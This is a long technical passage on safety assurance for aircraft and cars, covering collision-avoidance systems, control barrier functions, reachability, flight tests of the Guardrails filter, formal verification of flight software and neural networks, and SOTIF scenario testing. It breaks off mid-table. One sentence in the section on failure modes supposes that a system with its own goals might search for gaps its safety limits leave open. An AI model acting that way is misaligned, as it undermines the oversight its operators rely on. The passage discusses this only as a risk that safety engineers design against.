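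Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, currently counts 12 saves, or about one a year, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (*Auto GCAS*). The company's chief executive in Israel gave the same totals when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). Two Air Force Research Laboratory sources give lower figures, probably because they are older. One notice gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

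These totals are good evidence that the system saves lives. They leave out unnecessary activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a failure rate. The laboratory claims the system can prevent 98% of deaths of this type.

### Safe sets

The mathematics of runtime assurance starts from the difference between a state that is acceptable now and one that can be kept acceptable. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that currently break no rule the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller set inside it. From any state in the safe set, some permitted sequence of commands keeps the system there forever.

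For the car and the wall, write D for the distance in metres and v for the speed. The constraint set contains every state in which D is at least zero. The largest safe set contains the states in which the car can still stop, so D has to be at least v²/12. Define

h = D − v²/(2·6)

This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

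It is enough to check the edge of the safe set, rather than every step of an infinite future. If at every point on the edge some available command stops h from falling, using that command there keeps the system from crossing. Full braking does this for the car. D and the stopping distance v²/12 both fall at v metres per second, so h stays constant.

It is easy to find a small safe set but hard to find one large enough for the machine to do its job. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) observe in *The Safety Filter* that a robot that never moves is safe from collisions. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit because they couldn't find a safe enough gap to join a busy motorway.

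For most aircraft nobody can write down a formula like v²/12. Engineers can instead simulate the backup from the current state. The state is safe if the simulated path stays within the constraint set and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Auto GCAS uses a version of this method. The monitor doesn't have to calculate the whole safe set, because it only has to check whether the current state is in it. However, prediction errors grow with the length of the path, and a simulation that checks the path only at certain moments can miss a violation between them.

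### Control barrier functions

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function lets the safety filter correct the command gradually instead. The filter allows h to fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, and more and more slowly as it gets closer. The usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses a positive constant γ. In the worst case, h falls as fast as the condition permits, so h(t) = h(0)·e^(−γt). This value keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the system stays inside the safe set. For h to be a control barrier function, in every safe state the filter must also have at least one available command that meets the condition.

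Usually many commands meet it, and the filter picks the one closest to what the driver or the complex controller asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² over all commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the desired command already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that meets the condition. For cars and aircraft, dh/dt usually changes linearly with the command, which makes the correction easy to compute. For a single condition, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting command as a short formula that a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

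For the car, suppose the driver brakes at a rate b. Then D changes at −v and v changes at −b, which gives

dh/dt = −v + v·b/6

Putting this into the condition and solving for b gives

b ≥ 6·(1 − γh/v)

The table shows the least braking that the filter permits while the car is still travelling at 20 m/s. The third column is for γ = 1 per second and the fourth for γ = 2.

| Distance to wall | h | Least braking, γ = 1 | Least braking, γ = 2 |
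|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | none | none |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | none, but about to start | none |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

At 100 metres the driver can do anything, including accelerate. With γ = 1 the filter begins to brake at about 53 metres, and at 40 metres it brakes at 4 m/s² unless the driver is already braking harder. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake more sharply. As γ grows, the filter behaves more like the Simplex switch, which does nothing until 33 metres and then brakes with full force.

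The barrier function includes the stopping distance because the distance D alone would give the filter nothing to adjust. Its derivative, dD/dt, is just −v, which doesn't contain the braking command. The problem is worse for aircraft, because rolling changes how fast the aircraft turns, which changes its heading, which then changes its path. Molnar and colleagues compared three ways to build a barrier function for aircraft. They found that it takes care to get one that uses all the controls and makes the aircraft roll as well as pitch and change speed. They tested their filters only in simulation.

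The formula also assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car now needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the wall, the filter still calculates a positive h and commands 4 m/s², the most the road allows. But the car is already 10 metres past the last point where it could have stopped in time. Even if it brakes at 4 m/s² from there on, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but its guarantee doesn't hold on this road.

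These filters generally have difficulty with limits on commands. A designer can cap the command at what the machine can deliver, or relax the safety condition when no possible command meets it. Molnar and colleagues point out that either fix loses the formal guarantee. They leave the better methods for later work and tune their controllers to keep commands reasonable in simulation.

### Reachability as a game against the worst disturbance

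Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models the wet road as an opponent in a two-player game. The first player chooses commands to keep the system out of danger, while the second chooses disturbances, within stated limits, to force it in. The safe set consists of the states from which the first player can keep the system out of danger whatever the second does within those limits.

In the car example, the opponent can choose any grip between 4 and 6 m/s² at every moment. Its best choice is always 4, so the safe set contains the states where D is at least v²/8, and at 20 m/s the car needs 50 metres. The opponent's best choice is usually less obvious for an aircraft in gusty wind, because the most dangerous gusts might push one way first and then the other, just as the controller is correcting.

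The calculation works backwards from danger. Let m(x) be the margin in state x, for example the distance to the wall, and let f be the rule that gives the next state from the current state, the command u and the disturbance d. Start with V₀(x) = m(x) and repeat

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }

After n rounds, V is negative wherever the system is already in danger or the opponent can force it into danger within n steps. When the values stop changing, the states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set. The opponent picks d after seeing u, so the result errs on the side of caution. In continuous time, the repeated formula becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

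Computing and storing V becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. A computer normally stores V in a table with an entry for every combination of the variables' values. With 100 values for each variable, the car needs 100² = 10,000 entries. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified F-16 model with eight variables, which would need 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ entries, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Its model of a small drone has 13 variables and would need 10²⁶ entries. Each added variable makes the table 100 times larger, so faster computers hardly help. A table with only ten values per variable would fit in memory for the F-16, but it would divide a height range of 4,000 feet into steps of more than 400 feet.

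For this reason, engineers use the method mostly on small models, or to check how much of the true safe set a method that needs less computation has missed. Its guarantee also covers only disturbances within the stated limits. Some designers use probabilities instead and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider that appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more doubtful about self-driving cars, because a car may have to handle events that are too rare to show up in the statistics.

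### Flight tests from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew Guardrails, a filter derived from barrier functions, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. As far as they know, no one had put a filter of this kind on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

Guardrails avoids the enormous table by simulating a backup manoeuvre, which is a 180-degree turn at constant height. It takes h to be the smallest margin along the simulated turn, provided that the turn ends in a safe state. Instead of solving the optimisation above, it mixes two commands:

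command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft, but λ rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The constant β controls how early this change begins. Mixing the two commands may alter the pilot's command more than necessary, but the computer does not have to calculate how h depends on all eight variables.

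The team completed 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, separately and in combination. In one test he spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the aircraft towards a forbidden area, while Guardrails held it parallel to the boundary. In the height test he tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between those limits. He kept some control throughout, although the aircraft bobbed when he pushed against a limit. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

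The measured g-force went over the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, so the results don't quite support Singletary and colleagues' claim that Guardrails kept to the safety limits in every test. For this limit, the team had only capped the command and assumed a simple delay between command and response, and the real aircraft overshot. The paper reports these violations openly. Singletary also runs a company that develops filters like this one, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence considerably.

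The tests also leave open how well such a filter works with a learned controller, because the pilot in the Guardrails flights was human. In theory the filter doesn't depend on who gives the commands, and a pilot trying to break the rules is a hard test. Learned controllers have flown F-16s too. In May 2024 the Secretary of the US Air Force rode in one piloted by AI, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which worked on the project. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a later demonstration on the X-62, which an officer at the Air Force Test Pilot School presented as a step towards AI control of several sensors and air vehicles. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two decades of flights with an experimental aircraft whose controller includes a neural network. The main backup in those flights was a human safety pilot, which they say is the usual arrangement in flight tests of autonomous vehicles.

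Much of the research on learned controllers also uses the filter during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it gets. Many of its early actions are bad, so researchers can add a filter, often called a shield, to block the dangerous ones. Hsu and colleagues prove that a designer can train the controller for performance alone and still reach the best performance that any safe controller could, provided the filter uses the largest safe set and intervenes only when a command would leave it. Real filters cover only part of that set, so some performance is lost. A controller trained this way may also come to depend on the filter and behave badly without it, which makes the filter's failures more serious.

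### How runtime assurance fails

A wrong model is probably the hardest failure to notice, because the filter still indicates that the system is safe. The car on the wet road and the g-force overshoot are both examples. Engineers can add a margin, for instance by designing for 4 m/s² of braking on every road, but then the filter brakes much too early on dry roads and drivers will want to turn it off. A margin large enough for the worst ice would make the car almost useless.

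Bad sensor data can make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure of the F-16's navigation system that could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS checks the components it relies on and doesn't activate if one has failed, which leaves the pilot unprotected, perhaps when he needs help most.

A crash in Taiwan in January 2026 shows how this can happen. The F-16 didn't have Auto GCAS, and lawmakers pressed the air force to install it sooner. But Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer has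 failed. If he is right, a single fault could disable both the aircraft and its protection, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both.

Systems switch too late partly because of what users want. Auto GCAS waits until the last 1.5 seconds to avoid annoying pilots. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time, and a half-second delay in the sensors or the computer uses up a third of the margin.

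A filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down. During some Guardrails flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which is dangerous because an aircraft that flies too slowly cannot produce enough lift. The filter did not prevent this because its limits covered only height, position and g-force. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. Auto GCAS has a rule against activating during refuelling because someone thought of the tanker beforehand. A system with its own goals might search for gaps that the limits leave open.

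Adding more limits can also create conflicts between them. If an aircraft is just above its minimum height and another aircraft is coming down towards it, the collision rule may require it to descend while the height rule forbids it. Molnar and colleagues can merge several barrier functions into one, but they describe the general question of when the merged function still allows a safe command as an open problem.

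## Proofs about flight software and neural networks

The monitor, switch and backup in a runtime assurance design are ordinary programs, and a bug in any of them could leave an aircraft unprotected. Tests can find such bugs, but they can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or a model of it satisfies a specification, covers every input. Aviation has had rules for using such proofs as evidence since 2011, but a proof only helps with questions that someone can state precisely.

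### How a proof replaces a test

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out which objectives of DO-178C change when a company uses mathematical methods to specify and check its software. In the thrust-reverser example, a tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results, while a proof analyzes the program itself to show that no input can release the reversers in the air. If the authority accepts the proof, the company can drop the tests that would have checked the same requirement. While the supplement was still a draft, Joyce (2011) wrote in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the formal method has to be "at least as good as" the conventional one to replace it.

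The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems lists three kinds of method that DO-333 covers. In deductive proof, an engineer builds an argument and software checks each step. A model checker explores every state that a finite model of the program can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates a range that is certain to contain every value the program can produce. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) works through three examples of using these methods to satisfy DO-178C. NASA commissioned the work from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 gave them, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

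Engineers still have to test the program on the real computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover compiler errors or processor faults. With fewer tests, structural coverage also provides less information, so the company needs another way to find code that no requirement calls for.

The applicant also has to justify the proof method and the tool. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proven when it may be false. The applicant must justify every assumption, for instance that a speed sensor can't report more than 500 knots. The tool must also implement the method correctly. A tool that wrongly reports a proof does more harm than one that crashes, because the false proof replaces tests that might have found the bug.

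A companion document, DO-330, describes the evidence needed to qualify a tool, but makers of formal tools had little experience with qualification. NASA therefore paid for trial qualifications between 2014 and 2016. *DO 330 case studies KT* covers Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. *DO 330 case studies RC* covers another model checker, Kind 2. The qualifications were simulated, so they produced examples for applicants to follow but no approved tools.

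### Astrée and the Airbus fly-by-wire code

Airbus was using proofs on flight software years before DO-333 came out. It used Astrée, a tool that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing in 2001, at first with French public research money. Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store.

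Mathematical results from the 1930s imply that no method can always decide whether an arbitrary program contains a run-time error. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes Astrée's compromise, which is to report every possible error but sometimes also report errors that can't happen. If Astrée reports nothing, the program has no run-time errors.

One of the school's examples contains a loop that runs for ever and repeats this line:

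X = 0.9·X + 35

X starts at 5. It becomes 39.5 after one pass and 70.55 after two, and nobody can run the loop to the end to see whether X ever grows too large. An analyser can instead try a range, say from 5 to 400. If X is in that range before a pass, it is between 39.5 and 395 afterwards, which is still inside the range. X therefore always stays between 5 and 400. The range is wider than necessary, since X never exceeds 350, but it is narrow enough to rule out an overflow.

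The same example shows where false alarms come from. A digital filter, a piece of code that smooths a signal, calculates each output partly from its last two outputs, which it multiplies by 1.5 and −0.7. If an analyser tracks only that both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, their contribution could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M. The calculated range more than doubles with every pass, so the analyser reports an overflow. The real outputs don't grow like this, because the two earlier values are related and partly cancel out. Astrée uses special rules for filters to prove that the output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

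False alarms matter because a person has to investigate each one. If an analyser raises an alarm for 1% of operations, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 alarms. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the small number left by Astrée has to come down to zero. In another paper, they explain that to achieve this, the toolmakers first design the analyser for one family of programs, and its users then tune it for each program.

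In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms, so it proved that the program had no run-time errors. Airbus then used the tool on the A380's flight-control software before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

This success depended on the kind of program analysed, which doesn't use recursion or request memory while running, and does its work in a fixed order. A successor, AstréeA, handles programs whose parts run at the same time and can interrupt each other. According to *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR, after four years of work a version of it could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus code, but it raised many alarms.

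The A340 proof also covers only run-time errors. A program that moved the elevator in the wrong direction could pass without a single alarm.

DO-333 came eight years after the A340 result, and Airbus helped to write it. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, whose employers included Airbus and NASA, say the drafting group aimed to make formal methods a recognised approach. Airbus had a working method before the standard existed, but certification still mattered because recognition made the method more valuable to everyone who adopted it later.

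### The ACAS X table

Proofs can also concern what happens to the aircraft, as they do for the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. Large airliners worldwide must carry an older system, TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. In ACAS X, the advice comes from a table computed in advance by optimisation.

The designers assign a very high cost to a collision and a small cost to each alert, since pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them for nothing. They also give the computer probabilities for how the two aircraft will move. It then works backwards from the moment when they meet, and calculates the expected cost of each piece of advice a in each state s:

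Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, P is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The recommended advice is the one with the lowest Q.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert. If the chance of a collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so the system gives no alert. If the chances are 3% and 0.2%, the expected penalties are 30 and 12, so it gives the alert. This advice is the best on average if the probabilities are right. It comes with no guarantee for any particular encounter because the calculation, unlike Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, doesn't assume the worst disturbance at every step.

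A proof can supply one for some encounters. Suppose an intruder is approaching in level flight at the same height, and the system advises a climb. The aircraft's climb rate increases by 8 feet per second each second until it reaches 25 feet per second. From then on, the aircraft's total height gain is 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since the climb began. If it needs 100 feet of separation, the advice is safe only if the intruder is at least 5.6 seconds away. Engineers can derive and prove such a condition for each kind of advice, then compare it with every entry in the table.

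This model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion with separate decisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof of this type by Jeannin, Platzer and others, who looked for regions of an ACAS X table where collisions cannot occur. They also found states in which the table's advice was unsafe. The proof holds only for the motion it assumes, so in the example above it would no longer apply if the intruder also began to climb.

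### How Reluplex checks a neural network

For the drone version, ACAS Xu, the developers replaced the table with neural networks to save memory. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. They rounded the last two to a few values and trained a separate network for each combination. This gave 45 networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights.

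The networks only approximate the table, so proofs about the table don't apply to them. Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to prove properties of the networks directly. Each network has 300 ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and, if the result is positive, passes it on and is called active. Otherwise it passes on zero and is called inactive. Once Reluplex has fixed every unit as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve.

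The paper's own example has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier looks for a violation, an x in this range with y greater than 1. Two units give four cases:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible x | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | y = x | No |
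| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | y = −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | y = 0 | No |

No case contains a violation, so the specification holds for every x in the range, including values nobody would think to test. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would contain a counterexample such as x = 0.95, and anyone could confirm it by running the network. (Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always equal to its input, but that is true only when x isn't negative.)

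With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer can check them one by one. Reluplex postpones the splitting. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex design for runtime assurance. For example, to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5, it starts with every value at zero, then raises y to 0.5 and h₁ to 0.5 so that the sum is right. Now h₁ doesn't match its input, which is still zero, so the algorithm raises that input, and with it x, to 0.5. The input of h₂ becomes −0.5, so its output stays at zero, and the algorithm has found an answer without splitting on either unit.

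Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value, which often shows that a unit is always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough, because the ranges settled the rest.

They tested ten properties of the drone networks. The table gives some of the results, with the total computing time for each.

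| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, under one set of conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
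| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Simulations had already shown a disagreement between the network and the original table, and the counterexample in the last row confirmed it. The developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the specification hadn't allowed for that.

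Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex isn't fully sound, because computers round numbers. Rounding errors can be large. In one of the École Normale Supérieure's examples, a program calculates (x + 1) − (x − 1) for a large x and gets 134,217,728 instead of 2. Reluplex monitors its accumulated error and restarts part of the calculation when the error grows, which makes a false proof unlikely but not impossible. An applicant would have trouble defending this under DO-333.

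The proofs also concern only the advice. They don't show that a drone following it will avoid a collision. To show that, someone would have to combine them with a proof about the aircraft's motion, as Katz and colleagues suggest.

### Network verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become far faster since then, mostly because they calculate tighter ranges before they split. In the two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so simple ranges show only that y is at most 2. A better method bounds each unit by a line in x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the specification without splitting.

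The best tools apply this idea to whole networks on graphics processors and split only where the lines are too loose, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The field is also growing. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

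The drone networks are still among the test problems, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all of them, agreeing on 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs, whereas Reluplex had averaged nearly three hours on the first property in the table. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as a drone network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it.

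Network size is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove, because some of those 18 properties concern changes to a single pixel. On much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. One such image classifier correctly classified only 57% of test images, and the verifier could guarantee its answers against small changes on 35%.

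Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support an answer with a valid counterexample. The winner was one of them, with a single error. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors, even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about one type of image network, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT had also given ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the people who set these 200 questions had removed most of those with known counterexamples. ACT's extra proofs may be right, but the competition results don't show whether they are.

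The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to output a proof that another program can check. This would probably help with certification too, because a company could qualify a small checker instead of a large verifier that changes every year.

The report's acknowledgements list American military research programmes and public science funders in the United States and Germany, and two software companies that paid for the computing. No aviation authority is listed as a funder, but industry has contributed problems. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, because it wanted researchers to work on a realistic aviation case. Seven tools solved all 62 of the company's problems.

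### Specifying what a camera sees

The inputs to the Collins and drone networks are numbers with units, such as sensor readings, distances and speeds, so a requirement like "if the intruder is near and coming from the left, advise a strong right turn" can be written as a few inequalities. A camera, however, produces thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a runway or a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers train networks to recognise them.

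Researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount δ. This is useful against noise and deliberate tampering. But if the camera moves a metre to the left, most pixels can change by far more than δ, even though a person would see the same runway. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

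Boeing's TaxiNet is an aircraft example of this. It is an experimental network, developed in a DARPA programme, that uses camera images of the taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A controller uses the estimates to steer. A sensible specification would require the estimated position to be always within, say, one metre of the true one. The true position is just a number, but the specification also has to cover every image the camera could take from there, including images taken in rain, at dusk, or with rubber marks across the line.

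Researchers have found a partial way around this for the taxiing task. They train a second network, a generator, to draw taxiway images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading error, and the other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent everything else that affects the image. They then connect the generator to the network that steers, and the verifier treats the pair as a single network with four inputs. A formal specification is now possible:

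A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U

Here x contains the inputs, y is the steering output, A and b define a simple linear rule, and L and U limit how far the network may depart from it. The 2026 competition included 60 questions of this kind. Nine tools answered all of them, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and two numbers have to represent all variation in light, weather and surface. If the generator was trained on pictures taken on dry days, it may never produce snow, and then the proofs don't apply to a snowy taxiway. Someone has to show that the generated images are close enough to what the camera will see, which can only be done by comparing samples. The argument then depends on statistics again, which can't establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

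NASA has tried deriving the specification from the trained network instead of writing it in advance. Brat describes a tool called Prophecy, which looks for conditions under which a network seems to behave consistently, and then tries to prove that it always does under those conditions. A person still has to decide whether that behavior is what the network should do. NASA also tested TaxiNet on noisy data with a statistical tool, which needs no formal description of a taxiway but gives no proof.

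Cars have the same problem. In another set of questions from the competition, a generator draws a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the tools check whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The two best tools resolved 20 of the 21 questions and found counterexamples in 12. The images were no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Pedestrians would be harder because they vary much more than the backs of cars. A verifier could prove that the network detects every pedestrian the generator can draw, but if the generator had never learned to draw someone pushing a bicycle at night, the car could still fail to detect that person.

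## Searching for dangerous scenarios and arguing that a vehicle is safe enough

SOTIF covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. Proofs are little help against these dangers because nobody can specify every image that a car's camera might capture. Carmakers instead look for situations in which the car behaves badly, fix the problems they find, and argue that the remaining ones are rare enough to accept.

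### Triggering conditions and four kinds of scenario

A scenario is a stretch of driving, described by the road, the weather and what each road user does. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what the standard requires for each kind.

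| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1: no change needed | Area 2: assess the risk and change the design until it is acceptable |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4: harmless | Area 3: search for these scenarios and show that the remaining risk is low |

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, which is a poor measure of risk because mishandling one junction on a busy road can injure more people than mishandling a thousand rare scenarios.

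To find hazardous scenarios, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are things in a scenario that set off a weakness in the system and so contribute to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose weakness is that its radar covers too narrow an area on bends. The system works well until the triggering condition occurs, when the car comes up behind a slower vehicle on a curve. The carmaker could fit a wider radar, make the car slow down before bends, or remove sharp bends from the operational design domain. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) notes that conditions can also build up gradually. For example, a dirty lens may do no harm until it starts to rain at dusk.

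The carmaker then has to estimate how often the condition occurs together with a situation in which someone could get hurt. Suppose a camera works poorly when the sun is low, which is 1% of driving time, and children cross the road during 2% of driving time. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.02% of the time. But if schools let out when the winter sun is low, children might be crossing during 10% of low-sun driving, and the two would coincide 0.1% of the time, five times as often. The standard requires developers to account for such dependence, and for this they need data about ordinary traffic.

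The carmaker has to assess the risk from known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The statistical testing is difficult because rare events take a very long time to count. The carmaker must also set up field monitoring before release, so that it can reassess the risk after the sale if a new hazard turns up or traffic rules change.

### The research that SOTIF created

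Developers usually start with a general description, such as a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. To run a test, they have to choose exact values. Steps of 1 km/h for the car and 0.1 km/h for the pedestrian give 1,681 combinations. Adding eight variables with ten values each, such as rain, light and parked cars, raises this to about 170 billion. At a thousand simulations per second, running them all would take more than five years for this one kind of encounter.

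Choosing which combinations to test has become a research field. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 papers on it. Most of the methods reconstruct scenarios from recorded traffic. Others search for extreme cases, combine building blocks systematically or rely on expert knowledge, and a few choose at random.

The review concludes that none of these techniques produces scenarios that meet the standard's requirements. This is partly because the standard requires the scenarios to cover the whole operational design domain but gives no way to measure coverage. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur, so testers can't tell when to stop testing.

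Many of the papers cite SOTIF as their motivation without checking whether their scenarios would satisfy it. The number of papers per year was already growing in 2017, before the preliminary standard came out in January 2019, so SOTIF can't have started this research. It probably gave researchers already working on automated driving a shared vocabulary and gave carmakers a reason to listen to them.

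The work of Reichenbächer and colleagues is a clearer case of a standard leading to research. Two of the three work at Mercedes-Benz, and they take their research question from the clauses of ISO 21448 that call for traffic statistics. They plan to have customers' cars record each drive as a series of simple actions, such as "changes lane" or "brakes", with a curve fitted to each one. A car could send this summary over a mobile connection far more easily than the raw sensor data. Carmakers could then work out how often each scenario occurs, although the researchers had not yet decided how to represent the probabilities.

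### Falsification

Random simulation spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Falsification tries to steer the simulator towards a failure instead. It starts from a precise requirement, such as "always keep at least 2 m from the car ahead", and gives each simulated drive a signed margin, which researchers call its robustness. As *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) explains, the margin is positive if the drive met the requirement and negative if it didn't. For an "always" requirement, it is the lowest value at any time t during the drive:

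margin = min over t of (gap(t) − 2)

Here are two short drives, with the gap in metres at each second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 |
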